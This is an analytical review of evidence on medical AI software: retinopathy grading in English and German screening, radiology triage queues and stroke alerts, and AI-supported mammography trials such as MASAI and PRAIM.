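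This last comparison favors the software because a system got credit for flagging any disease, while a primary grader got credit only for calling it referable. In practice, a grader who records an R2 eye as mild retinopathy still passes the patient to a senior colleague, who can correct the grade. Primary graders recorded at least some retinopathy in 99.4% of R2 cases and 98.4% of R3 cases. Only EyeArt and NEC matched both figures.

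Another bias favours the humans, as Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge. A senior grader checked only 10% of the visits in which the primary grader saw no retinopathy, and the primary grade became final in the rest. If the primary grader missed disease in an unchecked visit, the study counted the grader as correct and any system that flagged the disease as wrong. A random 10% check would find only about one in ten of the primary graders' misses. Readers cannot tell from the published figures which of the two biases is larger.

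England's quality standards for human graders are a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80% for referable disease. Remidio was the only one of the eight systems to meet both, although it missed about 3,180 cases. EyeArt missed about 440 but did not meet the specificity standard. Rudnicka and colleagues argue that low specificity is acceptable when people recheck every positive result. They also want programmes to judge systems by the lower end of the confidence interval for severe disease, so that a system does not pass because its estimate was high by chance.

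### Differences by age and ethnicity

For R2 and R3, each system's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups, and the paper's conclusion that the systems performed equitably rests mainly on this result. The differences were larger for referable disease as a whole, mostly because of mild retinopathy with maculopathy. DRISTi, for example, detected 91.0% of referable disease in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients.

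But DRISTi also had more false positives in White patients (54.4%) than in Black patients (37.8%). EyeArt had fewer false positives in White patients (35.8%) than in Black patients (48.1%), with similar sensitivity in both groups. A pattern like DRISTi's can arise when a system generally gives one group higher scores, which makes the same threshold effectively lower for that group. Retinal pigmentation may contribute by affecting image quality. Because the direction of the difference varies between products, a fairness result for one product is weak evidence about another.

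MONA's sensitivity fell with age, from 90.2% in patients under 30 to 76.2% in those aged 75 and over, while its false positives rose slightly, from 14.4% to 16.9%. A new threshold can't fix both problems, because lowering it to catch the missed disease would add still more false positives. Rudnicka and colleagues think cataracts and small pupils are the likely cause. Human graders also did worse with older patients, but their sensitivity stayed above 92% in every age group, and EyeArt's was at least 97%.

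Patients' age also affects workload. DRISTi's false positive rate was 25.4% in patients aged 30 to 44 and 66.4% in those aged 75 and over, so a district with many older residents would save much less reading time than average.

### Poor photographs and poor eyesight

The main sensitivity figures leave out 5,622 visits that the human graders judged ungradable. A safe system should flag those patients too. When the researchers counted these visits as cases, MONA's sensitivity fell from 84.2% to 75.2%, NEC's from 98.7% to 95.9% and EyeArt's from 98.2% to 97.8%. These figures imply that MONA cleared roughly 3,500 of the 5,622 visits and EyeArt fewer than 300.

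Human graders in the programme also know how well each patient can see, but the software did not have this information. The researchers tested an extra rule that flagged anyone whose vision was 6/12 or worse. A person with 6/12 vision has to be 6 metres from an eye chart to read what someone with normal sight can read from 12. With this rule, the lowest sensitivity among the eight systems rose from 83.7% to 87%, and the lowest sensitivity for mild retinopathy with maculopathy rose from 79.5% to 83.6%.

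Rudnicka and colleagues call the increase in workload slight, which is fair for NEC but not for MONA. MONA sent 22.8% of visits to human graders before the change, and every system sent at least 35% after it, so graders' workload with MONA rose by at least half, or about 24,000 visits. Even so, the rule is simple to adopt because clinics already test patients' eyesight at screening.

### Setting a threshold on local data

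Six of the eight systems came with a second approved threshold, meant for more severe disease. These thresholds produced fewer false positives but missed more referable disease, though some systems still had high sensitivity for R2 and R3. If a product reports a continuous score, a clinic can also work out its own threshold.

In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) tested RetCAD at a diabetes centre in north-eastern Germany. RetCAD gives each eye a score from 0 (no retinopathy) to 5 (proliferative retinopathy). Staff photographed patients' retinas without dilating drops. Within a week, an ophthalmologist dilated each patient's pupils and examined the retinas to provide the reference standard. The team was based largely at University Medicine Greifswald, and RetCAD's maker, Thirona, supplied the analyses free of charge.

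The manufacturer treats a score above 2 as more than mild retinopathy. At that threshold, RetCAD detected only 70.4% of such disease among the 1,618 patients with photographs. The researchers then calculated sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold and looked for the one with the highest Youden index:

Youden index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The index is 0 for a test no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one. On a ROC curve, it is the vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal line for guessing. The index was highest at a threshold of 1.02, but the researchers set the referral threshold at 0.1 by hand to miss fewer cases. They named this version the "Greifswald modification". The counts below come from the UK NSC.

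| Referral threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index | Missed (of 267 with disease) | False positives (of 1,351 without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (manufacturer) | 70.4% | 93.9% | 0.64 | 79 | 83 |
| 1.02 (highest Youden index) | 86.9% | 82.7% | 0.70 | 35 | 234 |
| 0.1 (Greifswald) | 93.6% | 69.1% | 0.63 | 17 | 418 |

By the Youden index, the threshold that the researchers chose is the worst of the three. The reason is that the index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. Here, one point of sensitivity is about 2.7 patients and one point of specificity is about 13.5, so the index treats one missed case as equal to about five false positives. In general:

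False positives that equal one missed case = people without the disease / people with the disease

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.02 finds 44 more cases and adds 151 false positives, or 3.4 for each extra case. By the index, this is an improvement because the ratio is below five. Lowering the threshold further to 0.1 finds another 18 cases but adds 184 false positives, about ten for each extra case, so by the index it is not worthwhile.

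The figure of five reflects only how common the disease was at this centre, not a judgement that a missed case is five times as bad as a false positive. If 1% of patients had the disease, the same formula would count one missed case as equal to 99 false positives. The index also gives a missed proliferative case the same weight as a missed moderate one. In the London comparison, it would rank MONA first, at 0.71, and NEC last, at 0.29, almost the reverse of the systems' order by sensitivity.

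A screening programme can instead decide how many false positives it would accept to avoid one missed case, then choose the threshold that minimises the total of both errors, with each missed case counted as that many false positives. The number should differ between services, because a false positive takes up a grader's time in London but leads to an examination by an ophthalmologist in the German plan.

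When people check only the positives, they can remove false positives but can't recover missed cases, which is another reason to give missed cases more weight. Scotland already uses a system called iGradingM for first readings. On a test set with many difficult images, the software alone had a sensitivity of 93.0% and a specificity of 61.9% for any retinopathy or an ungradable image, according to UK NSC. Up to three levels of human grading removed most of the false positives and raised specificity to 90.0%, but sensitivity stayed at about 93% because the graders never saw the images that the software had cleared.

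The Greifswald results need confirmation in new patients because the researchers chose the threshold and measured its accuracy on the same people, which tends to overstate accuracy. About two-thirds of eyes scored between 0 and 0.1, which makes this threshold especially vulnerable to a shift in scores from a new camera. Poschkamp and colleagues warn that the best threshold may differ elsewhere, and recommend setting it once, on a representative sample, before routine use.

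A lower threshold also does not help detect disease in the 98 patients without a photograph, 46 of whom had more than mild retinopathy. Counting those 46 as missed reduces the Greifswald version's sensitivity from 93.6% to 79.9%.

### What the NHS has decided

UK NSC (2026) announced in May that it did not recommend automated grading in the diabetic eye screening programme. It opened a consultation on the new evidence, with a deadline of 3 August, and planned to consider the responses before updating its recommendation.

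The evidence review behind the consultation concluded that some systems are accurate enough. It found EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC comparable to human graders in sensitivity, including across age and ethnic groups. But it found too little evidence on whether the systems benefit patients or offer value for money. No study had replaced the primary grader with software, kept the later human readings, and compared the final grades with those of the all-human pathway. The review also found no British cost study published since 2020. Members of the London team had earlier estimated savings of £8–10 million a year, but with older software.

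The reviewers therefore recommended a trial of suitable systems within the working NHS service to measure costs and how senior graders behave when the software sends them many more normal images. As a safety measure, they suggested that graders temporarily recheck more than the usual 10% of visits that the software clears.

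## How triage software reorders the radiology queue

Radiology triage software sets only the order in which people read images, whereas the software in the English retinopathy proposals would determine which photographs a person reads. The FDA has cleared more than 87 radiology triage products over the past decade, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025).

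### From scanner to alert

When a scanner finishes a CT scan, it sends the images to the hospital's archive. The triage software copies them and checks that it can analyse that type of scan. Most products then look for a single condition, such as a brain bleed, a blood clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism) or a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries (large vessel occlusion), and flag the scan if they find signs of it.

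Some products change the radiologist's worklist by moving a scan to the top or showing a score beside it. Others send a pop-up alert to the radiologist's screen or a message to the stroke team. According to UTHealth Houston, the stroke product Viz LVO sends a message to clinicians' phones within moments of the scan.

Moving a scan up the queue saves at most the time it would have spent waiting. An alert to the stroke team can save more, because the doctors can look at the images and start preparing treatment before the radiologist has written a report.

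### How long flagged and unflagged scans wait

A simple model shows how much the gain depends on the queue. Suppose one radiologist reads scans in the order they arrive. Scans arrive at random, and reading times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 minutes, so many are short and a few are very long. If an average of λ scans arrive per minute and the average reading time is S minutes, the radiologist is busy for a share ρ = λS of the time.

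A new scan first waits for the radiologist to finish the scan in hand, if there is one. With exponential reading times, the remaining time averages S however long the radiologist has already spent, so this part of the wait averages ρS. The new scan then waits for the scans already in the queue. If the average wait is W, the queue holds λW scans on average, and reading them takes λWS = ρW. Therefore:

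W = ρS + ρW, which gives W = ρS / (1 − ρ)

When 5 scans arrive an hour, the radiologist is busy five-sixths of the time and the average wait is 50 minutes. The average wait falls to 5 minutes when 2 scans arrive an hour.

In a hospital where 10% of scans show a bleed, software with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity correctly flags 9.5% of all scans and wrongly flags 4.5%, for a total of 14%. This accuracy is realistic for bleed detectors. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues (2026) combined 51 studies and found a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%, although sensitivity was only 90.7% for FDA-cleared products.

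Suppose the radiologist always finishes the scan in hand and then takes flagged scans first. Flagged scans keep the radiologist busy for a share ρ₊ = 0.14ρ of the time. A flagged scan waits only for the scan in hand and any flagged scans ahead of it:

W₊ = ρS + ρ₊W₊, which gives W₊ = ρS / (1 − ρ₊)

An unflagged scan waits for the scan in hand, for everything ahead of it, and for any flagged scans that arrive in the meantime. The same reasoning gives:

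W₋ = W₊ / (1 − ρ)

| Average wait in minutes | 5 scans an hour | 2 scans an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Without software | 50.0 | 5.0 |
| Flagged scans | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| Unflagged scans, including missed bleeds | 56.6 | 5.2 |
| All bleeds, flagged or missed | 11.8 | 3.6 |
| All scans | 50.0 | 5.0 |

In the busy department, radiologists read a flagged scan about 40 minutes sooner than they would without the software. In the quiet department, they read it a minute and a half sooner, and any delay in the software's processing could cancel that gain. Scans showing the 5% of bleeds that the software misses wait longer than they would have without it. A radiologist might also read an unflagged scan less carefully; a later section discusses this risk.

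The last row shows that triage doesn't reduce total waiting time. It cuts the wait by about 41 minutes for each of the 14% of scans that are flagged and adds about 7 minutes for each of the other 86%, and these cancel out. This holds as long as flagged scans take as long to read as the others and the software doesn't speed up reading.

Waits also rise steeply as a department approaches its capacity. At 5.5 scans an hour, the ordinary wait would be 110 minutes. At 5 scans an hour, adding a second radiologist would cut the average wait to about 2 minutes for all patients, flagged or not. Triage software is therefore most useful where a hospital cannot add staff.

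### Checking the model

Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA published more general formulas that allow for several products and different reading times. With the numbers above, these formulas also give 9.4 and 56.6 minutes.

An earlier FDA model assumed that the radiologist drops the scan in hand whenever a flagged one arrives. A flagged scan then waits only for other flagged scans:

W₊ = ρ₊S / (1 − ρ₊) and W₋ = (W₊ + ρS) / (1 − ρ)

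In the busy department, the formulas give waits of 1.3 minutes for flagged scans and 57.9 minutes for unflagged ones. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) applies the model to a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, with 10-minute readings, 10% prevalence, 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity. Its plot shows a saving of about 36 minutes for the average patient with the disease, which matches the formulas. Its text gives a saving of about an hour for nearly the same setting, which cannot be right because the ordinary wait there is only 40 minutes. For a radiologist who is busy 30% of the time, the paper reports a saving of about 2 minutes, and the formulas give about 3.

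Comparing the model's predictions with what happens in a hospital is a better test. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied 11,252 chest CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism at an academic hospital in Chicago, before and after the hospital installed Aidoc's triage software. They measured turnaround time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report.

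For scans that showed a clot, average turnaround during weekday working hours fell by 22.2 minutes (95% interval 5.9 to 38.6), from 68.9 to 46.7. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model predicted reductions of 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times.

Workload explains the contrast. A new scan of any type arrived every 2.2 minutes during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, and each took about 6 minutes to read on average. Three radiologists would therefore be busy about 94% of the time during working hours and 64% outside them.

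The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hospital's records did not include the number of radiologists available. The researchers assumed three, although the department typically had three or four. With four, the model predicted almost no saving in working hours. The researchers also discarded 5,327 of the 16,579 scans because the recorded report time was earlier than the recorded end of the scan.

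Differences in waiting time could explain why earlier studies of lung clots disagree. Thompson and colleagues cite a study by Topff and colleagues of clots found on scans done for other reasons. Such scans are rarely urgent, and the median turnaround fell from 7,772 minutes, or more than five days, to 148 minutes with the software. In an emergency department, Schmuelling and colleagues found a reduction of only 7 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

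### Urgent patients the software does not look for

If a patient has a dangerous condition that the software was not built to find, their scan usually goes to the back of the queue with those of healthy patients. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a department in which a single product looked for blocked brain arteries, each reading took 30 minutes, and the radiologist was busy 80% of the time. At the threshold that saved the most time for patients with blocked arteries, patients with a subdural bleed (one between the brain and the skull) waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without the software. When the threshold was so low that the software flagged many healthy patients, the delay grew to about 50 minutes.

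With software for subdural bleeds added, patients with those bleeds went from waiting longer than they would have without triage software to waiting less. But when the researchers included subarachnoid bleeds, which occur on the surface of the brain and which neither product looked for, patients with those bleeds had a significant delay. The hospital could rank the flags so that radiologists read the most urgent condition first, but this reorders only the flagged scans and doesn't shorten the wait for other patients.

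The combination of products in this simulation was hypothetical, since many commercial bleed detectors look for several kinds of bleed. Mastrianni and colleagues also had no hospital data on several products running together. But the basic problem follows from how a queue works, and a hospital will miss it if it measures only how much sooner it reads flagged scans.

### What bleed detectors miss and what they flag wrongly

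*Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (published in July 2026) tested four bleed detectors on the same 436 emergency head CTs from a hospital in Seoul. Three neuroradiologists provided the reference standard and found 52 bleeds. Sensitivity ranged from 85% to 92%, a difference of about four patients, which is too small to rank the products.

The products differed more in their false alarms. The two best had positive predictive values of 98% and 90%, significantly higher than those of the other two. The researchers had excluded scans with serious motion or metal artefacts, so all four might do worse on the full range of emergency department scans.

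All four products found every bleed larger than 10 millilitres but missed 17% to 35% of the smaller ones. The typical missed bleed was under 1 millilitre. The paper prints these volumes in cubic millimetres, which must be a mistake, because bleeds that small would be invisible on CT. Patients with small bleeds generally have better outcomes, so these misses are less dangerous than the sensitivity alone suggests. But a tired radiologist is also more likely to overlook small bleeds, and the software puts the ones it misses at the back of the queue.

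A Danish hospital had much worse results with an older product. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) compared RAPID ICH with a first-year radiology resident on 844 consecutive usable scans from the emergency department. Two senior neuroradiologists found bleeds in 63 of the scans.

| | RAPID ICH | First-year resident |
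|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found (of 63) | 55 (87.3%) | 60 (95.2%) |
| False alarms (of 781 without a bleed) | 203 | 72 |
| Specificity | 74.0% | 90.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 21.3% | 45.5% |

Nearly four out of five flags were wrong, often because the software mistook thickening of the brain's outer lining or harmless calcium deposits for blood. Such deposits become more common with age. The scans dated from 2021, and the hospital used version 1.0 of the software. The maker reported a specificity of 94.3% for that version and 100% for version 3.0, so the Danish figures may not apply to the current product. They also come from one scanner and one resident, who read the scans during normal working hours.

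In the queue model, so many false alarms add surprisingly little delay for the bleeds that the software finds. The Danish software flagged 31% of scans. At that rate, in the department with 5 scans an hour, a flagged scan would wait 11 minutes instead of 9. An unflagged scan would wait 67 minutes, 17 longer than without the software, and one bleed in eight would be in this group.

But the modelled time saving depends on the radiologist always opening a flagged scan next. A radiologist who has found nothing in four out of five flagged scans may stop hurrying to open them, and the saving would then disappear. Antulov and colleagues warn of this "alert fatigue", but they measured neither it nor how long the software took to deliver its flags.

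### Why studies of turnaround time disagree

The largest of the hospital studies on brain bleeds found no benefit. Savage, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, studied 9,954 head CTs at the University of Alabama at Birmingham in 2021. Radiologists read the scans without Aidoc's software in the first phase and with it in the second. Average turnaround for scans with a bleed was 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 minutes with it.

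Accuracy did not improve either. The radiologists found 98.6% of bleeds without the software, which left little room for improvement, and 98.9% with it. Their specificity fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.3%.

Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection*, a study of a network whose radiologists read scans remotely for several hospitals. Average turnaround was 26.6 minutes shorter in June 2021, when the radiologists had an AI bleed detector, than in June 2020, when they did not. Three of the seven authors work for Avicenna.AI, a company that sells imaging AI.

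The 26.6 minutes are an average over all 572 patients, 88% of whom had no bleed. Reordering a queue only moves waiting time from some patients to others, so something else must have shortened the average. The radiologists could see the AI's output, so they may have read normal scans more quickly. The network may also have had more staff or fewer scans to read in the second June, or the pandemic may have disrupted its work in the first.

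The times for the individual steps support the same conclusion. The wait before a radiologist assessed the scan fell by 13.7 minutes, only about half of the total reduction. The rest apparently came from faster reading or reporting, which triage doesn't affect.

In the teleradiology study, the wait before assessment fell by 31.4 minutes for patients with a bleed. This figure is the one comparable to the Alabama result, but it comes from only about 35 patients in each group and was not statistically significant. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because the Alabama study found no gain for patients with bleeds and the teleradiology study was too small to establish one.

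Triage might work in one place and fail in another for several reasons, including where the flag appears. In Alabama, it appeared in a floating window separate from the worklist, and the researchers suggested this may have slowed the radiologists down, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*.

A Korean hospital used AI software to put a bleed score next to each scan in the worklist. *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow* (2025) compared 956 scans from the 35 days before and after the change. Before the change, radiologists read scans roughly in order of arrival, and the typical bleed was seventh in the day's reading order. Afterwards, it was first or second, but scans with a bleed still took 870 minutes on average to get a final report.

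Another possible reason is the length of the queue. Triage should shorten the time a scan waits to be read, but not the time spent reading it and writing and checking the report, and a turnaround of 147 minutes could be mostly either. The Alabama radiologists may also have already known which scans were urgent, for instance because the emergency doctor had phoned. A remote radiologist working at night for several hospitals is less likely to know this.

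A real gain can also fail to show up in turnaround time. Aidoc objected to the Alabama study, saying that radiologists often phone in urgent results immediately and finish the report later. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the Korean figure of 870 minutes. For the same reason, a shorter turnaround does not prove that the treating doctor learned of the bleed sooner. Aidoc added that it had updated its software since 2021.

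No study has tested any of these explanations directly. The three studies of brain bleeds were before-and-after comparisons, which cannot separate them. A hospital could run the same software in a separate window and in the worklist, assign the two displays at random, and record when a radiologist first opens each scan and when the treating doctor gets the result.

### Whether stroke alerts help patients

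The evidence is stronger for blocked brain arteries. The main treatment is thrombectomy, in which a doctor threads a thin tube through an artery, usually from the groin, and pulls out the clot. Brain tissue dies while the artery stays blocked, so hospitals measure the time from a patient's arrival to the groin puncture.

Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested Viz.ai's alerts in a randomised trial at four American stroke centres. Every centre started without the software and switched it on at a randomly chosen time, which helps separate its effect from general improvements over the period. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the trial compared 140 patients treated before the software was switched on with 103 treated afterwards. The time from arrival to groin puncture fell by 11.2 minutes, according to the review *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)*, and the time from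 CT to the start of treatment fell by 9.8 minutes.

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* points out that the centres introduced a secure messaging system for the stroke team together with the AI. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the messaging. The trial also included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so its times don't cover patients whose blockage nobody noticed. Sheth (2023) reports in *Effect Of Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection On Endovascular Therapy Treatment Rate* that, in a multi-centre randomised trial, the alerts did not significantly change how many patients with a blocked artery received a thrombectomy.

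Alerts might matter more in smaller hospitals that have to transfer patients for thrombectomy. *CATalyze-AI* (2026) covered 265 patients transferred from two such hospitals before or after the hospitals introduced an AI system. The study's main measure, the time from arrival to transfer request, did not change significantly. The time from arrival to groin puncture fell by 31 minutes, but the request came only about 2 minutes sooner, so most of the saving must have come later, during the transfer or at the receiving hospital. Because the study was not randomised, it is hard to attribute that saving to the software.

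Faster treatment is valuable only if patients recover better. In the trial by Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, the odds of living independently after 90 days were 1.3 times as high with the software as without it, but the 95% interval ran from 0.42 to 4.0, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or serious harm.

The trial was far too small to settle the question. In their 2023 queue paper, Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of thrombectomy trials in which every 15 minutes of faster treatment left 3.9% of patients with less disability. At that rate, saving 11.2 minutes would help about 3 patients in 100. That would be a worthwhile gain for software, but a trial would probably need several thousand patients to detect it.

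## Letting AI decide how many radiologists read a scan

In breast screening, an AI risk score can change how many radiologists read a mammogram and how soon they read it. Depending on the design, the number of readers is two, one or none.

### Double reading and three ways to change it

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In Germany the two work independently, and if either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that German screening still detected only 69.9% to 71.7% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. A shortage of experienced breast radiologists also makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries, according to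 *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

A risk score can change this arrangement in three main ways:

- One radiologist reads low-risk mammograms and two read high-risk ones. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this design.
- Two radiologists read everything, and the software warns a reader who clears a mammogram that it scores as highly suspicious. The German PRAIM study tested this.
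- Nobody reads the mammograms that the software scores as clearly normal. Vara's certificate of September 2026 permits this.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and early results. At four sites in southwest Sweden, 106,106 women came for screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 172 declined to take part, and a computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to a group after the radiographer had taken their mammograms. The women and radiographers did not know who was in which group, but the radiologists did. Swedish public bodies and cancer charities paid for the trial.

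In the AI group, a Dutch product called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The software failed to score 0.7% of examinations, which then had ordinary double reading.

The radiologists also used the AI while reading. They could see the score from the start and, for scores of 8 or more, could turn on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of having fewer readers from the effect of the scores and marks. The radiologists still used their own judgment. They were told to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled 38.9% of these women.

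| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 |
| In situ cancers | 68 | 45 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. Hernström and colleagues didn't measure reading time, but radiologists probably saved less than 44.2% of it, because most of the readings avoided were of low-risk mammograms, which are quick to read.

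The AI group had 29% more cancers detected (95% interval 9% to 51%) and only seven more false positives. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never do so. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. Some of these women may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that they were treated for a disease that would never have harmed them. However, both groups had the same number of lowest-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, and the AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group.

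### Interval cancers as the safety test

These figures don't show which cancers the single reader missed. Checking for missed cancers requires a count of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening. A design with fewer readers could miss more of these cancers even if the AI helps to find others. Interval cancers are typically more aggressive than those found at screening, and Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, calls their frequency "a central measure" of how well screening works, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

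Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, also help show whether extra detection is useful. Their rate should fall if the AI finds dangerous cancers early, but barely change if it mostly finds harmless ones.

The measure has two weaknesses. Many interval cancers were not visible at screening, so no reader could have caught them. Radiologists who looked back at the screening mammograms from 119 Swiss cases found visible signs of cancer in only 31.1% (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*). Also, a slow-growing cancer that a reader misses may not be found until the next screening, and then it does not count as an interval cancer.

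*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports MASAI's final results. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher.

The researchers designed the trial to test non-inferiority, which means showing that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Their margin was 20%, so the data had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the control group's. The upper limit was 18%, so the AI passed narrowly.

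This result makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller increase or establish a decrease. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a 95% interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. In a programme that screens a million women, that range is from 700 fewer interval cancers to 280 more. The press text carried by ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) therefore overstates the result by claiming that AI reduces interval cancer diagnoses by 12%.

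A 20% margin also allows more missed cancers than it seems to. If 31% of interval cancers were visible at screening, as in the Swiss cases, and the rest would have occurred however well radiologists read the scans, a 20% rise in the total would mean that radiologists had missed about 64% more visible cancers.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%. They calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers detected at screening by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers, so any extra detection raises it, including overdiagnosis. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

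Within two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although two randomised groups of this size should develop about the same number. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining 65 could be cancers found years early or cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and part of the difference could be chance. Later screening rounds should help distinguish these explanations, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group if the AI found them early.

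Even with these doubts, MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with AI support can safely replace two for most mammograms in a setting like Sweden's. Lång says many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported reading. However, the trial used one brand of mammography machine, mostly experienced radiologists and one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* retrospectively compared an older version, which gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, with a newer one, which gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would have sent more of those cancers to two readers. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers.

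### PRAIM and the radiologists' choice

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe PRAIM, in which two radiologists still read each examination at 12 German sites. Vara's software tagged some examinations as clearly normal in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for about the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist cleared one of these, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change or keep the decision.

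Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the warning appeared for 2,233, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. It is also not known how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct.

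Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used it. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others. They switched because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function for part of the study and its annotations did not display well in other software during consensus conferences. This switching left the control group with a larger share of suspicious mammograms.

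The researchers learned of this during the study and changed their analysis. They estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given who the readers were and whether the software had tagged it normal, and gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have gone either way. The adjustment made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
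|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

More than half of the reported gain in detection therefore comes from the statistical adjustment, which also turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The adjustment is reasonable, but it treats all examinations without a normal tag alike, whether they look faintly odd or show an obvious cancer. If radiologists also chose their viewer by how suspicious an image looked, some bias would remain. Eisemann and colleagues checked for this with a placebo analysis, which should show no effect if no bias remains. The difference was 0.8%, but the 95% interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a sizeable bias is still possible.

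PRAIM also leaves more doubt than MASAI about whether the extra cancers it detected were clinically important. In situ cancers of the milk ducts rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, accounting for more than half of the overall increase, while the rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. The paper does not report interval cancers, which needed two to three years of follow-up. Several of its authors work for Vara, including co-founder Stefan Bunk.

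### Vara's certificate for unread mammograms

In October 2025, Vara received a European certificate for its AI to act as an independent second reader alongside one radiologist. Under the September 2026 certificate, no radiologist has to read the clearly normal mammograms, and only one has to read each of the others.

The most relevant public evidence is a simulation in the PRAIM paper that recalculated the results as if nobody had read the 56.7% of examinations tagged normal. The adjusted detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15% lower. Radiologists had found 45 cancers in the tagged examinations, 1.6% of all the cancers detected, and these women would have received a normal result under the simulated rule.

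The simulation kept two radiologists for all the remaining mammograms, whereas the certificate requires only one, so it does not show what would happen under the minimum the certificate allows. It also could not show how radiologists would behave if they no longer read the easy cases. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, which ended in February 2023, so the results may not describe the current product.

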